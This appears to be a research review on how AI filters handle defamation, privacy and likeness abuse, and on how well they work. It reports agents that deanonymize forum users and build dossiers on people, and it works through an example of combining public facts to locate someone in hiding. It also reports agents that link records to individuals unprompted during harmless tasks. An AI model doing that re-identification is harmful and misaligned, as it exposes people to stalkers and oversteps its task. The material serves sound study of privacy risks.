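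| System | Average F1 | Relevant posts flagged | Relevant posts missed | Other posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 0.733 | 96 | 34 | 120 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.659 | 81 | 49 | 156 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.636 | 55 | 75 | 108 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.474 | 96 | 34 | 438 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, further trained | 0.741 | 56 | 74 | 24 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.644 | 47 | 83 | 73 |

The prompted models missed between 26% and 57% of the relevant posts. EuroLLM found as many as the best of them, but only by flagging more than half of all posts. The two models with the highest scores in the table behaved very differently. The further-trained model raised few false alarms but missed most of the relevant posts, while Gemma-4 26B found about three-quarters of the relevant posts but flagged more harmless posts than relevant ones. Gnadt and colleagues reasonably conclude that such systems could help select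 posts for human review, but should not moderate alone.

The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Given only the titles of the code's three sections, it scored 0.440, below the score of about 0.47 that a program would get by clearing every post. It scored 0.716 when the researchers asked it about each of the six steps separately and added labelled examples similar to each post. The examples may account for part of the gain. All the tests allowed only a true or false answer, and the open models' reasoning modes were switched off, so the results may understate what current models can do when they can reason through a case.

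The nearest-neighbour baseline outperformed most runs of the smaller models even though it contains no legal knowledge, which suggests that vocabulary alone predicts many of the labels. Gnadt and colleagues suspect that the posts are unusually alike, and expect the baseline to do worse on more varied material.

The labels do not depend on whether an accusation is true, so even a perfect score on this test would not show that a model can tell truth from falsehood. None of the labels would change if every factual accusation in the collection turned out to be false.

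### Scores by category

A model that detects violence well may still detect defamation poorly, so an average across categories can mislead. da Cruz Filho and colleagues report scores by category for the text model Llama Guard 3 8B, using prompts labelled by other researchers. Its F1 score was 0.775 for physical harm and 0.684 for self-harm, but 0.513 for the category that merges hate with defamation. The lowest score, 0.389, was for the category that includes doxxing and other disclosures of personal information.

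The words of a prompt may reveal less about whether it defames or exposes someone than about whether it asks for a weapon, which would explain this order. But differences in definition could also explain much of it. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues count leaks of confidential company information in the same category as doxxing, and no category of the public standard covers such leaks. Llama Guard would lose points for failing to flag them, even though its own definitions leave them out. Defamation and hate also share a score, so the result cannot show which of them the model detected less well.

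The test material consists of prompts, and a prompt can contain information that the finished text lacks. For example, "Make up a story that my neighbour stole from her shop" shows that the accusation is invented. A guard model could refuse this prompt without any information about the neighbour, but could not recognise the finished story as false. A good score for detecting defamatory requests would therefore not show that the model can detect false accusations that a user believes, or pretends to believe.

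Newer or larger models have better overall figures. In Liu and colleagues' comparison with human labels, Llama Guard 3 agreed with the majority on 79.5% of answers and missed 28.6% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-72B, a general language model used as a judge, agreed on 88.4% and missed 4.7%. Its agreement rose to 91.0% when the researchers used the probabilities it gave each point on a five-point harm scale and tuned the threshold to match the human labels. These results pool all the categories, so they don't show whether the errors fall mainly on defamation and privacy.

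*Shieldstral* reports an F1 score of 91.3% on a test with 52 detailed categories, including privacy violations. A language model created the test by rewriting harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. This method is good for testing whether a guard model can separate similar categories, such as physical violence and kidnapping. However, a text with invented personal details exposes nobody, so a guard model can score well on privacy by recognising what private information looks like. That would not help it distinguish a florist's address from the address of a woman hiding from a stalker.

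### Images that resemble real people

Image moderation has a further gap, because its categories often omit likeness. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested how well three moderation systems recognise harmful generated pictures. They took captions from news photographs, many of which name public figures, and used a language model to turn them into prompts for sexual, violent, hateful, stereotyped or self-harm images. They ran the prompts through five open image generators. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 pictures for each kind of harm, with at least four ratings per picture.

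The table gives precision and recall for sexual content and for violence, with the human ratings as the standard.

| System | Sexual: precision | Sexual: recall | Violence: precision | Violence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 98.2% | 30.4% | 93.4% | 68.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 64.7% | 70.7% | 93.7% | 63.4% |
| Google ShieldGemma | 10.0% | 20.1% | 59.3% | 37.2% |

OpenAI's system was almost always right when it flagged an image as sexual, but it missed about seven in ten sexual images. When a sexual image was randomly paired with another image, the system gave the sexual one a higher score 92% of the time. Lowering the threshold from the 0.5 used in the study would therefore be an easy way to catch more sexual images, though it would also cause more false alarms.

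Giakoumoglou and colleagues also examined harmful images that all three systems had missed. Some of the sexual ones resembled real people, and the researchers warn of non-consensual intimate imagery and damage to reputations. Several of these pictures were suggestive but not fully explicit. The bikini picture of the classmate is similar. A filter for explicit nudity may correctly pass it under its own rules, because swimwear is not nudity, but those rules do not depend on whose face the picture shows.

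This finding comes from selected examples, so it shows that such images can evade the systems but not how often they do. None of the five categories covered likeness or consent, and the raters did not record whether a picture resembled anyone. The score measures how sexual a picture is, so lowering the threshold would flag more sexual images of everyone, including invented adults and people who had consented, without detecting likeness or lack of consent.

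A test of likeness abuse would need pairs of equally explicit pictures, one showing an invented adult and the other a real adult who had agreed to take part in the study. Raters would have to judge resemblance separately from nudity. Even this test would measure only whether a system recognizes the real person. To test how the system handles consent, the researchers would have to tell it which uses that person had permitted.

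### What written policies add

One could object that these filters have fixed categories and too little context, and that a capable model with a detailed policy would do better. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tests such a system. The system searches a set of policy documents for the passages most relevant to a chatbot's answer. One language-model agent then argues that the answer breaks the policy, and another defends the answer. After two rounds, a third agent gives the answer 1 to 3 points for breaking the rules and 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 borderline, and anything lower safe.

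Written policies did help. On JailJudge, a set of attempts to get harmful answers from chatbots, a version using the open model GPT-OSS-20B without retrieved policies was right 81.7% of the time. The debating system reached 84.0% with the MLCommons policy and 88.7% with OpenAI's usage policies added. With Llama 3 70B, the MLCommons policy alone slightly lowered accuracy, from 83.3% to 82.3%, but both policies together raised it to 87.0%. The gain from adding the second set of policies is the clearest evidence, because only the policy text changed.

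Suleymanov and colleagues then replaced the safety policies with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism. The system classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, compared with 86 for the underlying model alone. One edit claimed that a particular ethnic group favoured a product. The system classified it as vandalism, partly because the claim had no source, without having to find out who bought the product.

The example suggests how a written rule can help with accusations. A filter can apply "block accusations without a source" by checking the text, but to apply "block false accusations" it would need a fact that the text does not contain. The rule about sources would catch many invented accusations, but it would also block first reports such as the nurse's, as already described. It would also let through an accusation with a made-up source unless the system followed the reference and read it.

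In a further test, the researchers gave the system European privacy and copyright law and 33 difficult cases. A legal expert agreed with the system on 31 of them (93.9%). The expert reviewed its verdicts and reasons instead of deciding the cases independently, which may have made agreement more likely. The result is still encouraging about legal reasoning, but it concerns how the law applies to a case as described, not whether the description is true.

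Models can also apply a rule against falsehood when they have the relevant knowledge. CourtGuard flagged an answer that recommended cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes, citing a policy against presenting false information as fact, although an existing dataset had marked the answer as safe. Medical information of this kind is plentiful in training data and does not change with the person asking, whereas no comparable body of text exists on what a neighbour did at work.

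### Rules about conduct and facts about people

Zhang and colleagues tested rule-following in more detail with SafePyramid, which contains 1,000 invented conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model under test has to list exactly the rules that the chatbot broke, usually about six. At the first level, it can judge each rule separately. The second level adds exceptions and conditions that change how other rules apply, and the third rewrites everything in the vocabulary of an invented regulatory system. GPT-5.5 found the exact set in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. This standard is strict, since one mistake counts as failure, and the researchers did not measure how well people do.

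Some of GPT-5.5's errors matter for defamation. It sometimes reacted to a keyword without checking who was making a claim, or whether the chatbot was repeating or denying it. A filter that made this mistake might treat "the police cleared her of theft" as an accusation of theft. The answer is in the text, so a better model can get it right. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest tested setting already improved its score at the hardest level by 14.5 percentage points, on a measure that gives credit for near matches.

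Smaller models also do better when researchers gather each rule's related exceptions and conditions in advance and present the rules one at a time. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open guard model from OpenAI that accepts written policies, found the exact set of broken rules in 13.6% of cases on average when it received each policy whole. On the same conversations, this rose to 32.3% when the policy was organised this way.

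In one SafePyramid conversation about defamation, a user wants to email neighbours a warning that a handyman "steals from elderly clients". A policy for this case might forbid the chatbot to write the email before asking for evidence. A guard model can check in the transcript whether the chatbot asked. It does not need to establish whether the handyman steals, which would be impossible because all the people and organisations in SafePyramid are fictional.

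Such rules can still protect real people by making a careless accusation harder to produce, but they usually check only the form of the evidence. One privacy policy in SafePyramid requires the chatbot to ask for proof when a user claims a legal exemption. The check counts as complete once the user supplies something like a credential or a registration number. A guard model can detect that a number appears in the conversation, but confirming that it is genuine requires access to the register.

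The improvements in these studies therefore come from clearer rules, better examples or more careful reasoning. None of them measures the effect of giving a filter the missing fact about a real person. In the earlier example of 100 accusations, 40 of them false, a filter that interprets the rule perfectly still makes at least 40 errors without the missing facts. If reliable records settle half of the true accusations and half of the false ones, the minimum falls to 20 errors.

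Researchers could measure how a detailed policy and a record of what happened each affect detection by testing one model on the same accusations with neither, each alone, and both. Some records should confirm the accusation, some should clear the person, and some should concern someone else with the same name. Otherwise, a filter that treated any court record as proof of guilt could score well.

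## Experiments on identifying and locating real people

Doxxing is hard to catch with a rule about content because each fact may be public and harmless on its own. The harm comes from linking the facts to one person and giving the result to someone who should not have it.

Suppose the woman hiding from a stalker writes under a pseudonym on a support forum. Over several months she mentions the town she has moved to, her work as a vet, and the brass band she has joined. The town has 60,000 residents, including 40 vets, and its only brass band has 30 players, or one resident in 2,000. If vets are as likely as other residents to play in the band, the chance that any of the other 39 vets does is about 2%, so the three facts almost certainly identify her. The band's website names its players, and the veterinary practice lists its staff and opening hours, both for good reasons. A chatbot that combines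 this information for the stalker tells him where she is during the day. A filter that checks each sentence separately would miss this, because each sentence reveals only a town, a job or a hobby.

A stricter filter could block any answer that ties an anonymous account to a name. It would protect her from the stalker, but it would also stop her from checking how easily he could find her.

### Linking anonymous writing to a person

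People could be identified from anonymous data before chatbots existed. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that ZIP code, birth date and gender were enough to single out about 87% of Americans, and other researchers later matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. These attacks needed structured data or hours of skilled work, so most pseudonymous accounts were safe in practice.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify people from what they had posted online. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from descriptions of the users' posts. The agent then tried to name each person from these descriptions. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no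 name for nearly all the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours, but they did not measure this.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify than those of people who link to their own LinkedIn page, who are not hiding their identity. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real attacks better than the rate of correct ones, but the share of matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the people searched for have an account to find.

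Another of their experiments shows why. A system using GPT-5.2 was given a person's LinkedIn profile and had to find their account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found the accounts of 45.1% of 987 people, compared with 0.1% for a method adapted from the Netflix attack. That is about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones, but everyone in the test had a Hacker News account. If an employer ran the system on 10,000 job applicants, of whom only 100 had an account, and it made as many wrong matches per person searched, it would match about 45 applicants correctly and link about 45 others to a stranger's posts. About half of the matches would be false, and some could lead the employer to reject an applicant.

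*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents sometimes linked records to individuals during harmless tasks without being asked to, and did so more often when asked. A filter that only looks for requests to identify someone would miss the unrequested cases. In the hardest version of the Netflix problem, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

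In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether AI models could identify real people from interviews with the direct identifiers removed. Answers about truly anonymous material can't be checked, so they generated 822 interviews from public information about people who had identified themselves on the discussion site Reddit. The best five of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews, and two of those five used models that anyone can download. Without web search, three downloadable models still named the right person in 15% to 28% of interviews.

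Many of the other names were wrong, but a stalker could avoid most of the errors by ignoring names that the models did not mark as high confidence. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high confidence.

Wen and Li's interviews came from web pages that the agents could often find, which probably made the task easier than with real interviews. Among 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic released with identifying details removed, Wen and Li verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 matches in the same collection, including cases where the evidence narrowed the interviewee to a small group, such as a paper's authors. Both counts leave out correct guesses that nobody could confirm.

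Two common protections were only partly effective. After Wen and Li masked names of people, places and organisations, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of a sample of identifiable interviews. Telling the models to respect privacy worked better, lowering accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But among the answers that withheld the name, all of which would pass a check for names, the agent had already retrieved the name in 37%, and 58% still described what made the person distinctive.

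Some models can identify the author of a text without search. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Their largest collection held 15,136 confidential reviews, written by 3,342 reviewers, of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for 5%. The conference never published who wrote which review, so the models could not have memorised the answers and apparently recognised the reviewers from their other writing.

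Fable 5.2 also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The privacy risk from this result is limited because Reddit already displays the account name beside each comment, and the name may not reveal its owner. The test did not cover people who keep a second, secret account, for whom the danger is greater.

Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more. Accuracy depended heavily on how familiar the writer was to the model. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, and none of the 91 by unfamiliar authors. Being unfamiliar to the model therefore protects a neighbour from this kind of recognition.

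### Building a file on a named person

That protection is weaker when an agent can search. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with a name and writes a dossier from sources that anyone can query online. According to a Russian news report on the study, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), about 140 volunteers agreed to let the agent investigate them, and 89 read and assessed the results. The average dossier was 12,800 words long and cost about $100, and the volunteers rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10.

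In this study, three professional investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about the families, relationships and locations of seven volunteers. The investigators got 55% right in about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% for $70. The investigators could use paid databases and AI tools but could not interview witnesses or visit places, so the comparison understates what they can normally do. The sample was also small. Still, the large cost difference matters even if the scores are only roughly equal, because few people would pay an investigator to look into an ordinary neighbour.

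The agent sometimes found home addresses, hidden relatives and evidence of affairs. One volunteer was certain that the address in the dossier appeared nowhere online. If the volunteer was right, a rule that allowed only published facts would have blocked the address, but not the separate facts the agent used to work it out.

Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false. The agent mistook a family cat with a Facebook page for a volunteer's sister, and it wrongly suggested that another volunteer had exaggerated their achievements. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the same study, participants thought 13% of the false statements they assessed could do significant harm. If these proportions held in a dossier of 300 statements, about nine would be false, and about one of those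 could do significant harm. A reader who had confirmed the 291 true statements would have little reason to doubt the harmful one, so a dossier can defame a person as well as expose them.

### Inferring personal details from ordinary traces

An agent can learn private facts about someone without knowing their name. In 2023 and 2024, researchers showed that language models could infer people's locations, occupations and incomes from ordinary posts. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of someone who complains about traffic near an "Industrial Area" roundabout and crowds at the mall before the sunset prayer, and recalls watching the Asian Games in 2010 after school. The place names and the prayer suggest Doha, in Qatar, and the memory suggests an age of about 28 to 33. The age range assumes the writer was at secondary school in 2010. A pupil who was seven then would now be only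 23, so a plausible inference can still be wrong.

*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) used the advertisements that people saw online instead of their writing. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the correct age bracket from a user's advertisements 41% of the time, compared with 21% for a simple baseline. Its average error was less than one bracket. With shorter browsing sessions, the model's guesses about age were closer than people's, but both did poorly on income.

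An age bracket that is right 41% of the time identifies nobody on its own and would be weak evidence in a dossier, but it becomes useful when someone combines it with other clues. In the brass band example, an estimated age could distinguish between two vets who both played in the band. Inferred details about health, religion or sexuality can also cause harm on their own, since the person may have chosen not to reveal them to anyone.

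### Locating a photograph

Tests of photo location usually measure how far a model's guess is from where the picture was taken. *VeilLens* (2026), which tests ways to protect photographs, uses 500 street scenes from 18 European cities. It counts how many guesses fall within 0.5, 1, 5, 10 and 100 kilometres, and treats any guess within 10 kilometres as a privacy failure.

The choice of distance changes what a score means. A circle with a radius of 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, while one with a radius of 0.5 kilometres covers less than one. A model that recognised a city and always guessed its centre would often succeed at 10 kilometres and usually fail at 0.5. A photograph that reveals someone's city gives away little for most people, but for the woman in hiding, the name of the town may be the one fact the stalker lacks, since he already knows that she is a vet.

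*Where on Earth?* (2025) excluded pictures containing personally identifying information from its test. This was responsible, but it means a good score would not show how well a model could find somebody's home from a photograph of their kitchen. The paper names stalking as a risk and recommends that models learn to decline requests for precise locations.

*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) proposes a more flexible rule, under which a model should answer "Where is this?" less precisely for a private home than for a public landmark. The method adjusts the model's internal signals to change how precise the answer is, and the researchers report a better balance between revealing too much and too little. The content of the picture does help here, since a model can see whether it shows a living room or a cathedral. But the person asking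 may own the living room, and identifying the cathedral in a picture taken an hour ago of a woman standing outside it could help a stalker find her.

### Testing whether information suits its recipient

Researchers can test for this using Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. They describe each flow in five parts, then change one part and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. In this invented pair, someone asks a veterinary practice's AI assistant for an employee's address.

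| Part of the flow | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A vet at the practice | A vet at the practice |
| Sender | The practice's AI assistant | The practice's AI assistant |
| Recipient | The practice's payroll firm | A client of the practice |
| Type of information | Home address | Home address |
| Condition | To post her a letter | To post her a letter |
| Correct response | Share it | Withhold it |

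Someone has to decide which response in these experiments is correct. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes two methods: taking the norms from legislation, and asking people to judge short scenarios whose parts vary. Surveys can show what most people expect, but those people may not know that a particular vet has a stalker.

A recipient's role can also be legitimate in one setting and not in another. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) tests conversations in which one AI model seeks private information from another. The conversations differ in whether the setting calls for the information and whether the asker has a suitable role, and sharing is right only if both are true. If a doctor asks about a patient's medication at a dinner party, the role is suitable but the setting doesn't call for the information, so a filter that checked only for the word "doctor" would wrongly allow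 sharing.

*PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 44,000 artificial dialogues and emails, in which models did better when someone spelled out the norm. It also describes tests on live shopping sites, where web agents revealed unnecessary information through clicks and navigation five times as often as through written text. A filter that read only the text would miss most of those disclosures.

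An agent could avoid every leak by sharing nothing, so good benchmarks also count useful information that the agent fails to pass on. *Capable but Careless* (2026) measures both for agents that operate several computer applications, and *CI-Work* (2026) does so for office tasks, with 125 scenarios that each contain four items to share and four to withhold. In *CI-Work*, agents leaked more to managers than to subordinates, and generally leaked less to people outside the company. This suggests that they adjust somewhat to the recipient, though they may defer too much to managers. GPT-5.2 both generated the test cases and graded the answers, so the benchmark may reflect how that model judges what a manager should see.

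People disagree about many of these judgments too. *SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit add-ons for AI assistants, and flagged 307 of the 563 that handled personal data. Most often, the add-on sent data to a recipient that its stated purpose did not justify. The system's verdicts matched those of human annotators 83.2% of the time, but scored only 0.35 on kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. The researchers call the agreement substantial, but it is modest, and the 307 are better read as candidates for review than as confirmed violations.

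### How the laboratory tasks compare with real incidents

*Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (Veitch, Shem and colleagues, 2026) examines 257 privacy incidents from 2024 news coverage in the United States, Britain and Australia. It leaves out data breaches and covers cases where the technology worked as intended but somebody was harmed. Many attacks on individuals needed few resources and little technical skill. The more powerful methods, such as broad surveillance, usually affected whole groups or had no particular target.

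The hardest laboratory tasks can understate the danger. A model that cannot identify an anonymous interviewee may still help someone find an address, which can be enough for a stalker. Veitch and colleagues mention an online gamer who used another player's internet address to find their home and then harassed them. But their incidents predate the cheap agents of 2026, which can give an unskilled person the abilities of a professional investigator. Scattered records have also been combined in real cases. In 2021, a media organisation bought app data from a broker, linked it to a Wisconsin priest's phone and determined that he had visited gay bars. The data had not harmed him until it was connected to his name, after which he resigned.

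The sample cannot show how common doxxing is. Victims who never learn how a stalker found them are unlikely to appear in the news, and the researchers excluded some familiar kinds of abuse, such as harassment that follows from social media posts. They also counted targeted advertising and mass surveillance as harmful without requiring an article to describe the damage. Still, the incidents support one feature of the recipient tests. Harm often arose when several people or companies handled the information in turn, so a benchmark with a single sender and a single recipient would miss what the recipient does next.

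Researchers have studied this kind of harm less than other privacy risks. *Position* (2025) found that only 5.8% of the published work it reviewed dealt with inferring personal details indirectly, and much of that predated current language models.

### Who is asking, and why

The abilities that help a stalker also have good uses. The Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes how journalists used AI agents, under human supervision, to sift ten thousand Russian social media posts for an investigation into a nationalist vigilante movement. A bank may need to link several loan applications to one fraudster using different names. Families and police search for missing people with the same clues a stalker would use, such as an old account or the background of a photograph.

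A model that refused all such requests would protect some people but leave others worse off. In Paleka and colleagues' study, 42% of volunteers thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help. These volunteers had agreed to an intrusive search, so their views may differ from the public's, but many had just seen what a dossier could contain.

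A partial refusal can still be dangerous. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT answered a request about mass political profiling by describing a method, but it declined to supply a working script. Someone with programming skills could write that script.

A better rule would depend on who is asking and what they intend, but the request may not make either clear. "My sister has disappeared and I need to find her" could come from a worried brother or from the man she fled. Both could supply her photograph, date of birth and a convincing account of her last known movements. An assistant that cannot tell them apart could help the user contact the police or a missing-persons charity, which can tell the woman that someone is looking for her without telling that person where she is. She could then decide whether to get in touch.

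## Surveys of when people object to being depicted

Only the person an AI output is about can say whether they object to it, but the people who label training data for filters usually judge harm without hearing from that person. If their judgements change with the person depicted, the labels contain some information about that person. If the judgements change more with who is judging, the labels partly reflect whom the developer hired. Researchers have studied such judgements mainly by asking people to rate *vignettes*, short imagined scenarios that vary one detail at a time.

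In *Violation of my body* (2024), an early study of this kind, Brigham and colleagues surveyed 315 people in the United States using 18 vignettes. In every vignette, respondents imagined a deepfake of themselves made without their consent. Georgetown computer scientist Elissa Redmiles gives an example of the wording such surveys use in *Consent in the Age of AI* (2026), a podcast with Renée DiResta and Kate Klonick. Respondents imagine that "a stranger created a video showing you as a cartoon having sex" and rate how acceptable that would be.

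Brigham and colleagues' respondents strongly opposed making the fakes and opposed sharing them even more, especially if they showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people who only looked for such material. The answers also varied with the maker's relationship to the respondent, and with the respondent's gender and views on sexual consent. The opposition to making a fake fits Kirkpatrick's view that making one can be wrong in itself, though some respondents may have objected only because they feared the file would leak.

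### Changing the person in the picture

Brigham and colleagues' respondents always imagined themselves being depicted, so their answers can't show whether people judge depictions of celebrities differently from those of other people. *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements* had earlier tested this in two experiments, with 290 and 364 people. According to PsyPost's *New research links deepfake to psychopathic tendencies* (2022), respondents were more lenient when the victim was a celebrity or a man, and when the maker kept the image for private sexual use instead of sharing it. In the first experiment, only men judged celebrities differently from other victims.

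Filters that work by recognising famous faces protect celebrities but would probably miss the neighbour, whom these respondents would have considered more seriously harmed.

Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, showed each of 1,925 adults in the US, the UK and Australia one of six AI-generated nude images, of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. The three women had the same body apart from skin tone, as did the three men, and none of the six was a real person. Respondents had to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photograph from a social media page, used an app to undress the person in it, and shared the result on the same platform. They then rated statements about harm, such as that the person "may feel sexually violated", from 1 to 5.

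The table shows average ratings of the harm from making the image. The last column shows each gap divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary.

| Comparison | Higher average | Lower average | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a woman or of a man | 4.17 | 4.04 | 0.17 |
| Image of an East Asian or of a Black person | 4.13 | 4.08 | 0.07 |
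| Woman or man giving the rating | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.34 |
| Australian or American giving the rating | 4.19 | 3.96 | 0.31 |

The respondent's gender made about twice as much difference as the gender of the person in the picture. Across the whole sample, the gap by race was too small to distinguish from chance. But American respondents thought making the image harmed the Black woman less (3.78) than the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11), as Eaton and colleagues had predicted before collecting the data. They found no such difference in the UK or Australia, but suggest that respondents there may have guessed the study was about race and tried harder not to appear prejudiced.

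These gaps are small, but they could change whether an image is labeled harmful. If a developer applied that label whenever an image's average rating reached 4, the same set of images would average above the threshold with British raters (4.17) and Australian raters (4.19), but just below it with American raters (3.96).

Neither Brigham's team nor Eaton's included fakes that the person shown had agreed to, so neither could measure how much permission changes people's judgements. Researchers could measure this by showing all participants the same picture and telling only half of them that the person in it had approved it.

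### When the face and the body belong to different people

A face-swapped pornographic video depicts two real people, the one whose face it shows and the performer whose body it uses. In *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ*, 321 people read vignettes about one or the other, some of which described the victim as a sex worker. Respondents blamed the victim more, and expected less harm, when the video used the victim's body instead of their face. The difference was larger when the vignette described the victim as a sex worker. Respondents still considered the act equally criminal in every version.

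Respondents' judgements clearly depend on who is depicted, but that doesn't make them a good basis for a rule. A performer whose body appears under a stranger's face has no more control over the video than the stranger does. ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026) reports harms that such respondents may underestimate, including body dysmorphia and self-censorship among people targeted by deepfakes.

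Redmiles interviewed people who publish sexual images of themselves for money. Some saw unauthorised sharing or editing of those images as theft, because someone else was trying to profit from their product. Others saw it as theft and also as a sexual harm, much as people who had never sold such images would. Redmiles does not say how many held each view.

The journalist Ana Ornelas found both complaints in interviews for AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat*. Laura, an experienced sex worker in the UK, was used to putting revealing photographs of herself online, but she felt betrayed when she discovered an altered picture of herself kissing a famous person. All the sex workers in the investigation had lost income because they had become afraid to advertise. An ex-girlfriend of Annie, a sex worker from Poland, also sent fake nudes of Annie to Annie's family and revealed the sex work. The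 images spread online, and Annie had to move after people worked out the address from parts of the house and neighbourhood shown in the original photographs.

A rule based only on theft could compensate Laura for lost sales but would address little of what happened to Annie. A rule that treats sexual images of sex workers as harmless because they publish such images themselves would fail both of them, since people who agree to one picture haven't necessarily agreed to others.

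Laura remembers people asking what she had expected, given what she posted. Julie, a journalist in Rio de Janeiro who became a target of Grok-generated nudes in early 2026, heard the same from friends, although she had posted only ordinary photographs. Eaton and colleagues measured this attitude with statements such as that people who post a photograph online give up the right to decide whether it becomes a deepfake. Average agreement with the three statements blaming the victim for the image being made was 2.58 out of 5 in the US and 2.26 in the UK. Both averages are below the midpoint, but far enough above 1 that many respondents did not reject such statements outright.

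Ornelas works for the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance (ESWA), which campaigns on these issues, and drew on 25 victims' accounts. The accounts are good evidence of what can happen, but not of how often it does. ESWA's *Toward Safer Intimate Futures* draws on interviews with a broader group of 52 European adults who share intimate images for pleasure, money or both, including 23 sex workers.

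### Public figures, voices, the dead and satire

Participants in the vignette experiments were more lenient about depictions of celebrities, but this does not match what celebrities themselves describe. *What do you expect?* (Twomey, Foley and colleagues, 2025) analysed public statements by celebrities who had been targeted with sexual deepfakes. It calls them "usees", meaning people on whom others use a technology without their knowledge or consent, and describes the obstacles they met when they sought help. This evidence leaves out celebrities who decided to say nothing, and those who spoke were addressing an audience.

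Research on voices has mostly involved interviews. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), researchers played people clones of their own voices from two commercial services, ElevenLabs and Speechify. People preferred the ElevenLabs clone for quality and accuracy in two-thirds of responses, but its greater realism also seemed to cause more concern. In 52% of responses, people favoured a robotic voice because listeners could tell it was not human. A few participants considered using their clone for work, such as giving a presentation. A person could therefore welcome their clone or be alarmed by it, depending on who controls it.

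In *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), deaf and hard-of-hearing participants worried about how cloned voices would be stored and used. They connected the risk of misrepresentation to their own experience, because how they sound can affect how seriously others take them. Proposed safeguards included explicit consent, openness about when a voice is synthetic, and accountability for misuse. These studies explain why people care about their own voices, but they don't show whether people would judge a clone of a minister's voice differently from a clone of a neighbour's.

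Researchers cannot ask the dead whether they object to being depicted, so they have studied the bereaved. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) examined how people engage with "generative ghosts", AI systems that use a dead person's data to produce new statements in that person's manner. The comfort a mourner may find in such a conversation is not evidence that the dead person would have agreed to it. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026) argues that a survivor's relationship with the deceased may justify access to old material without giving the survivor broad authority to speak for the dead person. Researchers could ask living people what they would allow after their own deaths, and whether a relative should be able to overrule them.

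Satire is harder to study because an objection from its target may be no reason to suppress it, as the Falwell case shows. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of England and Wales in which people most often described the deepfakes they had seen as humorous (43%), scams (43%) or political (42%). People who laughed at a deepfake of a politician may still not think that anyone should be free to make deepfakes of them.

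A maker's claim that a depiction is a joke is a poor test of whether it is harmful. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey in which people who had shared sexual deepfakes most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. A better experiment would show respondents the same parody about a senator and about a shop assistant, with and without a label. Researchers could then separate tolerance for mocking the powerful from tolerance for jokes in general.

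### How many people report being depicted

Henry, Beard and Berryessa (2024), in *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries*, surveyed more than 16,000 people. Respondents in every country considered such imagery harmful, women more strongly than men. Of all respondents, 2.2% said they had been victims, and 1.8% reported behaviour that counted as perpetration.

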